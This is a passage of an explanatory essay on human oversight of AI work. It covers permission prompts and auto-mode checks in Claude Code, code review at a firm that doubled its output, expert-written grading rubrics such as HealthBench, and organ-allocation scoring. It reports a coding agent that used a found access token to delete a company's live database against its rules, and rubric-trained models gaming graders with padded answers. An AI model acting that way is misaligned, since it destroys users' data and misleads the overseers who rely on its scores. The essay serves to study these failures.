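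The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone, and let the other 110 through.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention after many approvals. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, although Anthropic's guide for users says that people are just clicking through by the tenth approval. Showing people fewer prompts might help a little, but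 it would not make reviewers like these a reliable safeguard.

It is uncertain how far this applies to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known which files mattered. A developer who has spent three years on a program might notice at once that a command would erase its customer records, but she might also trust an agent that has behaved well for months and read even less than the testers did.

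Anthropic offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

Anthropic, which sells the product and gains if people let it run for longer, says that auto mode users among its business customers produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the check let through and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. An earlier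 Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious in some ways. The version it describes missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

### What the approval rates can't show

The 97 per cent figure is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every prompt were safe. The table compares five reviewers, using an invented figure of 5 dangerous prompts in 1,000. The row for the automated check combines results from two versions of the check, with the 89 per cent catch rate taken from the experiment and the 0.4 per cent rate of wrongly blocked actions from the engineering post.

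| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts stopped, of 5 | Safe prompts refused, of 995 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Stops every danger, but is fussy | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 0.15 | 29.85 | 97% |
| Catches danger as often as the testers | 0.7 | 29.3 | 97% |
| Automated check | 4.5 | 4 | 99.2% |

Three of these reviewers each approve 97 per cent of prompts, but the share of dangerous commands they stop ranges from all to almost none. The five dangerous prompts are only 0.5 per cent of the total, so catching or missing them barely changes the approval rate. The automated check approves more prompts than users do and still stops most of the dangerous commands. If real users are like the testers, nearly all the commands they refuse would have done no harm.

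The 39 per cent figure has a similar problem, because in many rejections the developer is probably specifying what she wants rather than correcting a mistake. If she likes most of a plan but wants a smaller limit on photographs, she can choose "No, keep planning" and explain the change, and this counts as a rejection. Anthropic also recommends planning mainly when the developer is unsure of the approach or the change affects several files, and a first proposal is less likely to suit her in those cases.

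So the two rates show that the same users who approve commands with little scrutiny are quite willing to reject a plan, but not that people are better at finding errors in plans than in commands. A fair comparison would require planting a known flaw in a plan, as the vendor planted a dangerous command, and counting how many developers notice it.

### What changes with experience

In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically around 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, moving from in the loop to on the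 loop as they approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent is working.

That reading is plausible, but not all the interruptions are oversight. In a sample that Anthropic sorted by reason, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came from people who already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

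At the time of the study, Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed the settings, so part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people finding the setting. Now that auto mode is the default, a similar rise would be even weaker evidence of trust.

The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offers a choice between approaches. The developer then specifies something she had left open at the start, at a point when her answer affects the work.

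### What developers specify instead

Developers who no longer approve each action can still set limits on the agent before it starts. Anthropic's guide recommends a written specification that names the parts of the program involved, says what is out of scope, and ends with a check that the whole feature works. It says that making the specification precise is a better use of time than watching the agent, but offers no measurements to support this. Anthropic's June report found that 15 per cent of novices' sessions met its strictest measure of success, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users of at least intermediate expertise. But it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice.

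Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes permission rules of different strengths for what the agent may do as it works. An "ask" rule can require a prompt to the developer before the agent opens any pull request, even in auto mode. A "deny" rule forbids an action altogether, and neither the automated check nor a later request from the developer can override it. She can also tell the agent in conversation not to publish anything until she has reviewed it. The check will then block publication, but this limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops her message. Anthropic's documentation explains elsewhere that the program enforces permission rules, whereas written instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

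Vague instructions make the automated check less reliable too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a pull request doesn't specify whether the agent may overwrite the history of changes, so the check has to infer this. Better detection of dangerous commands would not fix these cases, because the user hasn't clearly stated what the agent may do.

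Users sometimes specify what an agent may do without much thought. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" to get rid of a prompt has made a policy, much as the shop's clerk did with her forty refunds. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest of them while it is running. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts switched off.

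A developer who never opens the settings works under Anthropic's rules, which by default block actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and releasing changes to the live system. For developers who want their own settings, the software can use the project's files and recent commands to draft a description of their trusted systems, and sometimes rules as well. The developer accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit single entries afterwards. Accepting it means approving a specification, and the published figures don't show how carefully people read these drafts.

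### When skipping a check is rational

Approving without reading need not be careless. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Reduced to a single kind of check, the condition for checking is

*e* × *φ* × (*r* × *G* − *C*) > *V*

where *e* is the chance that the AI's work is wrong, *φ* is the chance that the check finds the error, *r* is the chance that the worker then gets it right, *G* is what success is worth compared with failure, *C* is the cost of redoing the work, and *V* is the cost of the check.

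The developer and her employer put different values on *G*. In an invented example, the agent's code is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a £5 check finds half the errors. Each attempt to fix an error she finds costs £30 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A failure matters to her as much as losing £100, because it means an awkward meeting and a spoiled afternoon. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × (80 − 30), or £2.50, to her, which is less than its £5 cost, so she skips it. If the same failure costs her employer £1,000, the check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × (800 − 30), or £38.50, to the employer, so the employer would pay for it.

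With these numbers, she will check only if the agent is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, while the employer wants her to check whenever the error rate is above 1.3 per cent. If the agent's error rate fell from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, she would therefore stop checking while the employer still wanted her to continue. The same reasoning may apply to permission prompts. Reading 1,000 of them for ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, and if five are dangerous, someone else might bear most of the loss.

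The model also predicts abrupt changes in delegation. The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A slightly better agent can therefore lead a developer who checks badly to switch from writing all her code to writing none of it, and the quality of her work may then fall. A small improvement in her checking skills can have the same effect if it is enough to make delegation attractive but not enough to make it safe.

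Employers could respond by rewarding either good results or checks they can observe. In the model, rewarding observable checks makes checked delegation more common, with effects that vary with the worker's ability. In a real team, the observable part of a check might be a comment on a pull request, which people can write without properly reading the code.

The paper is theoretical. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data using one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician agreed with the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, and spent about a third less time on each case with AI. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that AI made the clinician worse, and Huang and colleagues don't offer the example as a test of the model.

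### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests accepted into the company's code. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

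The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, but He and colleagues also found that the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled most of the extra load by approving without comment.

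Because the total grew so much, the number of pull requests with a commented human review still rose by roughly two thirds. Per thousand pull requests, however, these reviews fell from about 390 to 210, and the number that no human had reviewed grew about ninefold. Catalini and colleagues would expect this kind of change where checking costs more than a firm is willing to spend.

The available measures showed no damage. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written pull requests were not followed by an unusual number of fixes. Perhaps much of the old human review had added little, or the automated reviews were good enough. He and colleagues warn that these measures don't capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The firm had also put no limit on AI spending, and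 its experience may not be typical.

He and colleagues found that, after the mandate, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to acceptance. The decline in review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews than from misplaced trust in AI code.

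Evidence from public projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to get human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A few very productive contributors whose work gets little review could explain the gap.

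He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and set targets for how much people should review and how thoroughly. Both steps apply specification to the review process itself. Otherwise, the busiest reviewers in effect decide which changes skip review whenever they approve something they had no time to read.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with login details. It then used an access token it found in an unrelated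 file to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and no person had to confirm it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane had given the agent written safety rules. When he asked it afterwards what had happened, it listed the rules it had broken, in what he calls a confession. A model can generate such a text without any access to what caused its earlier actions, so the text is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The incident shows the weakness of rules that only the model applies, because the token allowed the deletion and Railway's software carried it out.

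The limits that could have stopped the agent were missing in several places. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the company's design didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers requested through its website, but deletions through the route the agent used were immediate and irreversible. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

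Crane wrote his account before he knew whether he would get the data back, and at first he had to work from a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway recovered the database within days, apparently in full.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone before any destructive action, such as having a person type the name of the volume. This would reserve human approval for a few rare and serious actions. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment with the testers is a reason not to rely on a simple yes-or-no prompt, though typing a name takes more attention than clicking a button. Railway's 48-hour delay works even if the user reads nothing, as long as someone notices within that time that the data is gone.

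## Experts who write the criteria for grading AI

A coding agent can run a test to find out within seconds whether its program works. No such test exists for medical advice, a contract or an algebra lesson, so AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write rubrics, which define a good answer as a list of criteria, usually with points attached. A second AI model, the grader, then does nearly all the verification by checking each answer against the criteria. Companies use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

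### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models reply in 5,000 conversations about health. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

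According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks each criterion separately as met or not met. The answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

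Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C, and a doctor writes this (invented) rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 | met | not met |
| Asks about feeding and wet nappies | +5 | met | met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +3 | not met | met |
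| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | 17/20 = 0.85 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

Answer B leaves out the most important advice and recommends a drug that doctors don't normally give to babies so young, yet it scores higher than an empty reply, which gets 0. The doctor may well think B is worse than no answer. The heaviest penalty HealthBench allows, −10, would only lower B's score to 0, so she would have to add another negative criterion, perhaps for suggesting that the parent can wait at home.

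A single conversation can have a negative score. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and sets a negative average to 0. An average can hide dangerous answers. The same survey notes that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

### How far doctors and the grader agree

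OpenAI checked the grader against physicians, using 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether a response met one of the consensus criteria. It measured agreement with macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria actually met that the grader finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by answering "met" every time. Perfect agreement gives 1, and tossing a coin gives roughly 0.5.

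GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored the physicians against one another and got 0.672, compared with 0.698 for a smaller open model. A model grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. This is a modest achievement, because all these scores are closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

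*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, shows how much the disagreement affects scores. Two physicians grading the same 911 items reached an agreement score of 0.756, but their scores for each case still differed by 0.235 on average. A second doctor might easily have given Answer A 0.6 instead of 0.85. The paper also compared model graders with physicians on 52 of the original English cases, where the models reached 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians 0.728.

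OpenAI's check also covers only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's answers, and 85 per cent of the criteria had each been written for a single conversation. Graders may find a specific criterion such as "recommends ibuprofen" easier to judge than a general one, but the agreement figures can't show whether they do.

HealthBench also includes sample answers by physicians. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that these answers do not score highly under the physicians' own criteria. The doctors may have written the answers in a hurry, or they may list everything an answer might contain when writing a rubric but mention only the two or three things that matter when talking to a patient.

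### From rubric to training reward

A company can also use the rubric to train the model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader marks each one against the rubric. A formula turns each answer's marks into one number, the reward. The training method then adjusts the model so that answers with rewards above the average for that question become more likely. This repeats over thousands of questions, without a doctor having to read any of the answers.

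*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula from HealthBench's. An answer earns points for each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of all the criteria's points, ignoring minus signs. Answer A gets (17 + 8)/28, or 0.89, and Answer B gets 10/28, or 0.36, so training makes the model answer more like A.

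Suppose the model produces Answer C, which is A plus a long, incorrect explanation of how to take a temperature. The criterion requires only an explanation, not a correct one, so C gets the full reward of 1. Once most answers resemble A, training will favour C. This is called *reward hacking*, where the reward goes up while the quality it was supposed to represent goes down.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured two causes of it by training a small open model on medical and science questions. The first is grader error. They trained the model with a weak grader and with a strong one, and had a panel of three stronger models check the graders' verdicts. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

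The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The baby rubric allows this mistake because "asks about feeding and wet nappies" combines two criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) investigates the same problem in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test built on 525 conversations with clinicians.

The second cause is the rubric itself, which a better grader can't fix. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 per cent of questions when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains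 than all the ways an answer can go wrong, and about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material.

The judges without a rubric were also AI models. The training rubrics came from a collection that another project had generated automatically, so doctors' rubrics might have done better. HealthBench's physicians included more penalties, but about 76 per cent of the weight still rewards inclusion. The trained model's HealthBench score also kept rising in the same run in which the judges without a rubric judged that quality fell, so a higher HealthBench score can go together with worse answers.

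There are several partial remedies. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. The most direct remedy is to write more penalties, although experts can only write them for mistakes they have thought of. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that in two industry tests on medical documents, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models.

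### Why criteria change once people see outputs

Experts often don't think of a mistake until a model makes it. This is one cause of criteria drift, the change in people's criteria as they grade. The study that named it, *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners who build products with language models. They used a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of sample outputs, and chooses the automatic checks that best match those ratings. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, which was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

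Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. Another, unsure whether to accept names taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

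Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake improves the specification. Participants who relaxed "all" to "most" might have realised what they needed, or they might have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it had only nine participants in sessions of about an hour.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024; final version 2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for grading AI answers to three tasks in their field, such as advising someone who wants to lose weight. The experts then read three AI answers to each task and revised or added criteria. Ten people who had used a dietitian or tutor did the same, as did five AI models.

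The study confirmed the drift. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. But the answers also seem to have influenced what people thought was important. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. After reading, experts, clients and models all tended to write criteria that described features of the answers, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. The study had no group that revised its criteria without seeing any answers, so some of the additions may come from having more time to think.

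Some researchers hide the answers from the people writing the criteria, so that no particular answer can bias them. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote criteria from the instructions alone. These rubrics were very useful for judging answers, which suggests that much of a specification can be written before anyone sees an answer. The researchers still tested the criteria on model responses afterwards.

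Drift in the criteria may also lessen over time. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a chatbot project, experts revised their criteria when they compared the chatbot's outputs with a model grader's scores. When they later used the chatbot themselves, they found usability problems but made no major changes to the structure of the criteria.

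The evidence suggests that experts can write down much of what they want in advance, as the dietitians did when they set numerical limits for sugar, fibre and protein before reading any answers. But they can't write down everything, because some requirements become apparent only when an output breaks them. Anyone who defines good decisions therefore has to keep reading individual decisions, or at least a sample of them. Training makes this more important, because it changes the outputs and can produce faults that no one had seen when writing the rubric. Benchmark criteria, however, must stay fixed if scores from different months are to be comparable.

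### The market for criteria

Several firms recruit professionals to write criteria and sell the results to AI developers. One of the largest is Mercor, founded in 2023 and now valued at $10 billion, according to Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers*, a summary of a Bloomberg story. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers.

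Advertised pay varies widely. Mercor's listing for a generalist offers $50 to $60 an hour, and Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms recruit specialised professionals at $100 or more. The top of the range in October 2026 was $400 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*.

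Hourly rates are a poor guide to income, because the work can stop at any time. The report in 凤凰网 follows Katya (a pseudonym), who had lost her content marketing work to AI. She agreed to have monitoring software on her computer and joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She was counting on the money for the deposit on a flat. Her experience is consistent with the terms in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, under which people are independent contractors and projects may end early.

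The word "expert" covers a wide range of people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Mercor listing accepts current postgraduates, whose duties include writing "evaluation materials" for advanced models. A rubric by someone who has never practised could look as precise as one by a consultant with twenty years' experience.

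It is unclear who owns the finished criteria, but Katya had little control over how anyone used hers. Her managers called the customer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. She could not see how a model trained on her criteria behaved, or correct a criterion that turned out to be wrong. Research on criteria drift suggests that people who write criteria need this feedback. HealthBench, by contrast, is open, so other researchers could adapt it for Japan, apply it to Google's answers and point out that most of its weight rewards inclusion.

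### The Codifier's Curse

A video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that she jokes with her friends that "I'm training AI to take my job someday", according to Futurism. Catalini and colleagues, the economists who expect verification to become the scarce input, call this the *Codifier's Curse*. When senior professionals turn their unwritten knowledge into criteria and examples, it becomes training data that makes their work cheaper to automate. The economists expect this to reduce the supply of human expertise just as oversight becomes more valuable.

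They describe the experts' choice as rational, and an example with invented figures shows how it could be. Suppose 1,000 dermatologists can each earn £8,000 by writing a set of criteria, and every set reduces each dermatologist's future income by £100. Whatever the others do, a dermatologist who writes one is £7,900 better off. If they all do it, each earns £8,000 and loses £100,000. A dermatologist who refuses gives up the £8,000 and reduces everyone's loss, including her own, by only £100.

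Experts can also lose their work before they start writing criteria for AI. Katya lost hers before she had written any, because ChatGPT could already do much of it, so refusing to write rubrics would not have saved her job.

An obvious reply to the Curse is that standards change. Medical guidelines are revised, models make new kinds of mistake, and once models improve enough that they all meet a criterion, it can no longer be used to tell which one is better. If so, AI companies will have to keep coming back to the experts, though they may need fewer of them, and for different work. Longreads, commenting on the Verge report, observes that the number of people doing this work may keep rising while each job lasts only until machines can imitate it. In the ethnographic study, the experts also taught their standards to the developers, who came to feel that they knew how the experts would apply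 the criteria and used their own judgement alongside the experts' when they evaluated the chatbot.

The strength of the reply also depends on whether models can write the new criteria themselves. *RubricBench* tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be difficult, many of them with a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. AI judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58 per cent of the time, and rubrics written by people raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. Two annotators and a senior reviewer worked on each human rubric, so this compares a small team with a machine working alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered the accuracy of an older model, GPT-4o, from 55.6 per cent with no rubric to 42.9 per cent.

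Tkachenko and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, called Rubricon. A model drafts five rubrics, and Rubricon keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then tries to write bad answers that the rubric would miss, adds criteria to catch them, and removes criteria that mislead. The researchers used Rubricon's rubrics and experts' rubrics to rank the same eight answers to each question. The rank correlation between the two sets of rankings averaged 0.43 over four benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship) and was 0.39 on HealthBench. GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts, and newer models have overtaken it, so current systems may well do better.

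A correlation of 0.43 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree, which the study doesn't show. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so the correlation between two experts' rubrics could also be well below 1. Experts sometimes write poor rubrics too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry questions because some of the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people who compared rubrics for research questions preferred those from one automated method to the human-written ones.

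Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve automatically generated rubrics. Their employer, Handshake AI, has a commercial interest in expert-made data. Starting from a generated rubric saves a great deal of time, but the expert then approves a draft instead of writing the rubric herself, and she could fall into the same habits as the developers who click through permission prompts.

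Model-written rubrics can reduce the demand for experts even if they aren't as good as the experts' own. Tkachenko and colleagues used Rubricon's rubrics to train a small model on 1,204 HealthBench questions. On 500 other questions, the model's score under the physicians' criteria rose by 20.5 per cent. Physicians still contributed, because Rubricon worked from their existing sample answers.

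## Organ allocation: turning public values into weights

A patient waiting for a lung transplant in the United States can look up every criterion that affects her place in the queue, how many points each one is worth and how the vote to adopt it went. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, publishes all of this under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). By contrast, Katya, the marketing writer who drew up criteria for an AI company, never learned who was using them.

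Since 9 March 2023, according to HRSA, each lung candidate has received a single composite score for each donor, and the candidate with the most points gets the first offer. The OPTN calls this approach *continuous distribution*. The scoring rule includes statistical predictions, but it doesn't learn from the results of past transplants. Its formulas change only when people vote to change them. People also still approve each match. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), the transplant team has to decide quickly whether an offered organ suits the patient, and if it refuses, the offer moves to the next candidate's hospital.

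### The official weights

The previous system sorted lung candidates into 36 categories and ranked them only within each category. In an example from *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for the OPTN's Board, a very urgent patient with a compatible blood type 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of a patient with an identical blood type at 249 miles, because the category boundary was at 250.

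In the composite score, being two miles further away costs almost nothing. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the maximum points for each attribute, before and after a change that took effect in May 2026:

| Attribute | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
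| Blood type that fits few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that fits few donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

A formula converts each fact about a patient into points. Under the 2023 rules, a patient who the model predicts will live *d* days of the coming year without a transplant gets 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24 points for urgency. A patient predicted to live *t* days of the five years after a transplant gets 25 × *t*/1,826 points.

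Suppose a donor's lungs could go to either of two adults, Ruth or Daniel. Without a transplant, Ruth can expect to live 200 days of the next year and Daniel 300. After a transplant, they can expect to live almost equally long, 1,400 days for Ruth and 1,420 for Daniel. Ruth's hospital is 600 nautical miles from the donor and Daniel's is 40. Both have type O blood, and neither gets points for anything else.

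| | Ruth, 2023 | Daniel, 2023 | Ruth, 2026 | Daniel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3.42 | 0.81 | 3.23 | 0.76 |
| Survival after a transplant | 19.17 | 19.44 | 18.10 | 18.36 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 8.10 | 9.99 | 9.75 | 14.76 |
| **Total** | **35.69** | **35.24** | **35.80** | **38.60** |

Ruth gets the first offer under the 2023 rules and Daniel gets it under the 2026 rules, although nothing about either patient has changed. In 2026, the OPTN changed both the weight on distance and the curve that turns miles into points. The new weights alone would have reversed the order, putting Daniel ahead by 38.8 to 38.2 under the old curve. The new curve extends his lead to 2.8 points.

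### Predictions, curves and weights

The two survival figures are predictions that statistical models make from facts such as the patient's age, diagnosis, need for oxygen and how far she can walk in six minutes. Researchers can check these predictions against what later happens to patients. The weights are judgements in the economists' sense, because no amount of survival data can show whether a child should get 20 points or 10, or whether someone who once donated a kidney deserves 5.

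The shapes of the curves are also value choices, although they look like technical details. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, so each additional 100 expected days adds 1.4 points. Points for urgency rise faster the less time a patient is expected to live without a transplant. Under the 2023 formula, a patient expected to live 200 days instead of 300 gets 2.6 more points, and one expected to live 100 days instead of 200 gets 6.3 more. The official table gives urgency and survival after transplant the same weight, but their effect on the ranking also depends on the curves and on how much the candidates differ.

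The curve also accounts for much of the 2026 change. A patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to get about 72 per cent of the points available for distance, and now gets 25 per cent. Anyone who followed only the headline weights would see distance rise from 10 to 15 per cent and miss the larger part of the effect on distant patients.

Precise scores can also rest on imprecise predictions. If the model had expected Ruth to live 213 days instead of 200, Daniel would have been ahead under the 2023 rules too, and no model can reliably detect a difference that small. When the OPTN consulted on a similar system for kidneys, a commenter cited in HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) asked it to examine whether small score differences are meaningful and whether some grouping is needed after all. Grouping would bring back boundaries, so a patient just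 below one would lose out over an equally small difference.

### How the committee chose the weights

The OPTN's lung committee began by finding out how much weight the old rules gave each factor. Researchers used revealed preference analysis, which finds the weights that best reproduce the existing rankings. For adult donors, the weights were 81 per cent for proximity, 10 per cent for medical priority, 5 per cent for blood type and 4 per cent for age. Proximity dominated because the old rules sorted patients by distance before considering anything else. Miller and Alcorn note that nobody had analysed the system in this way before.

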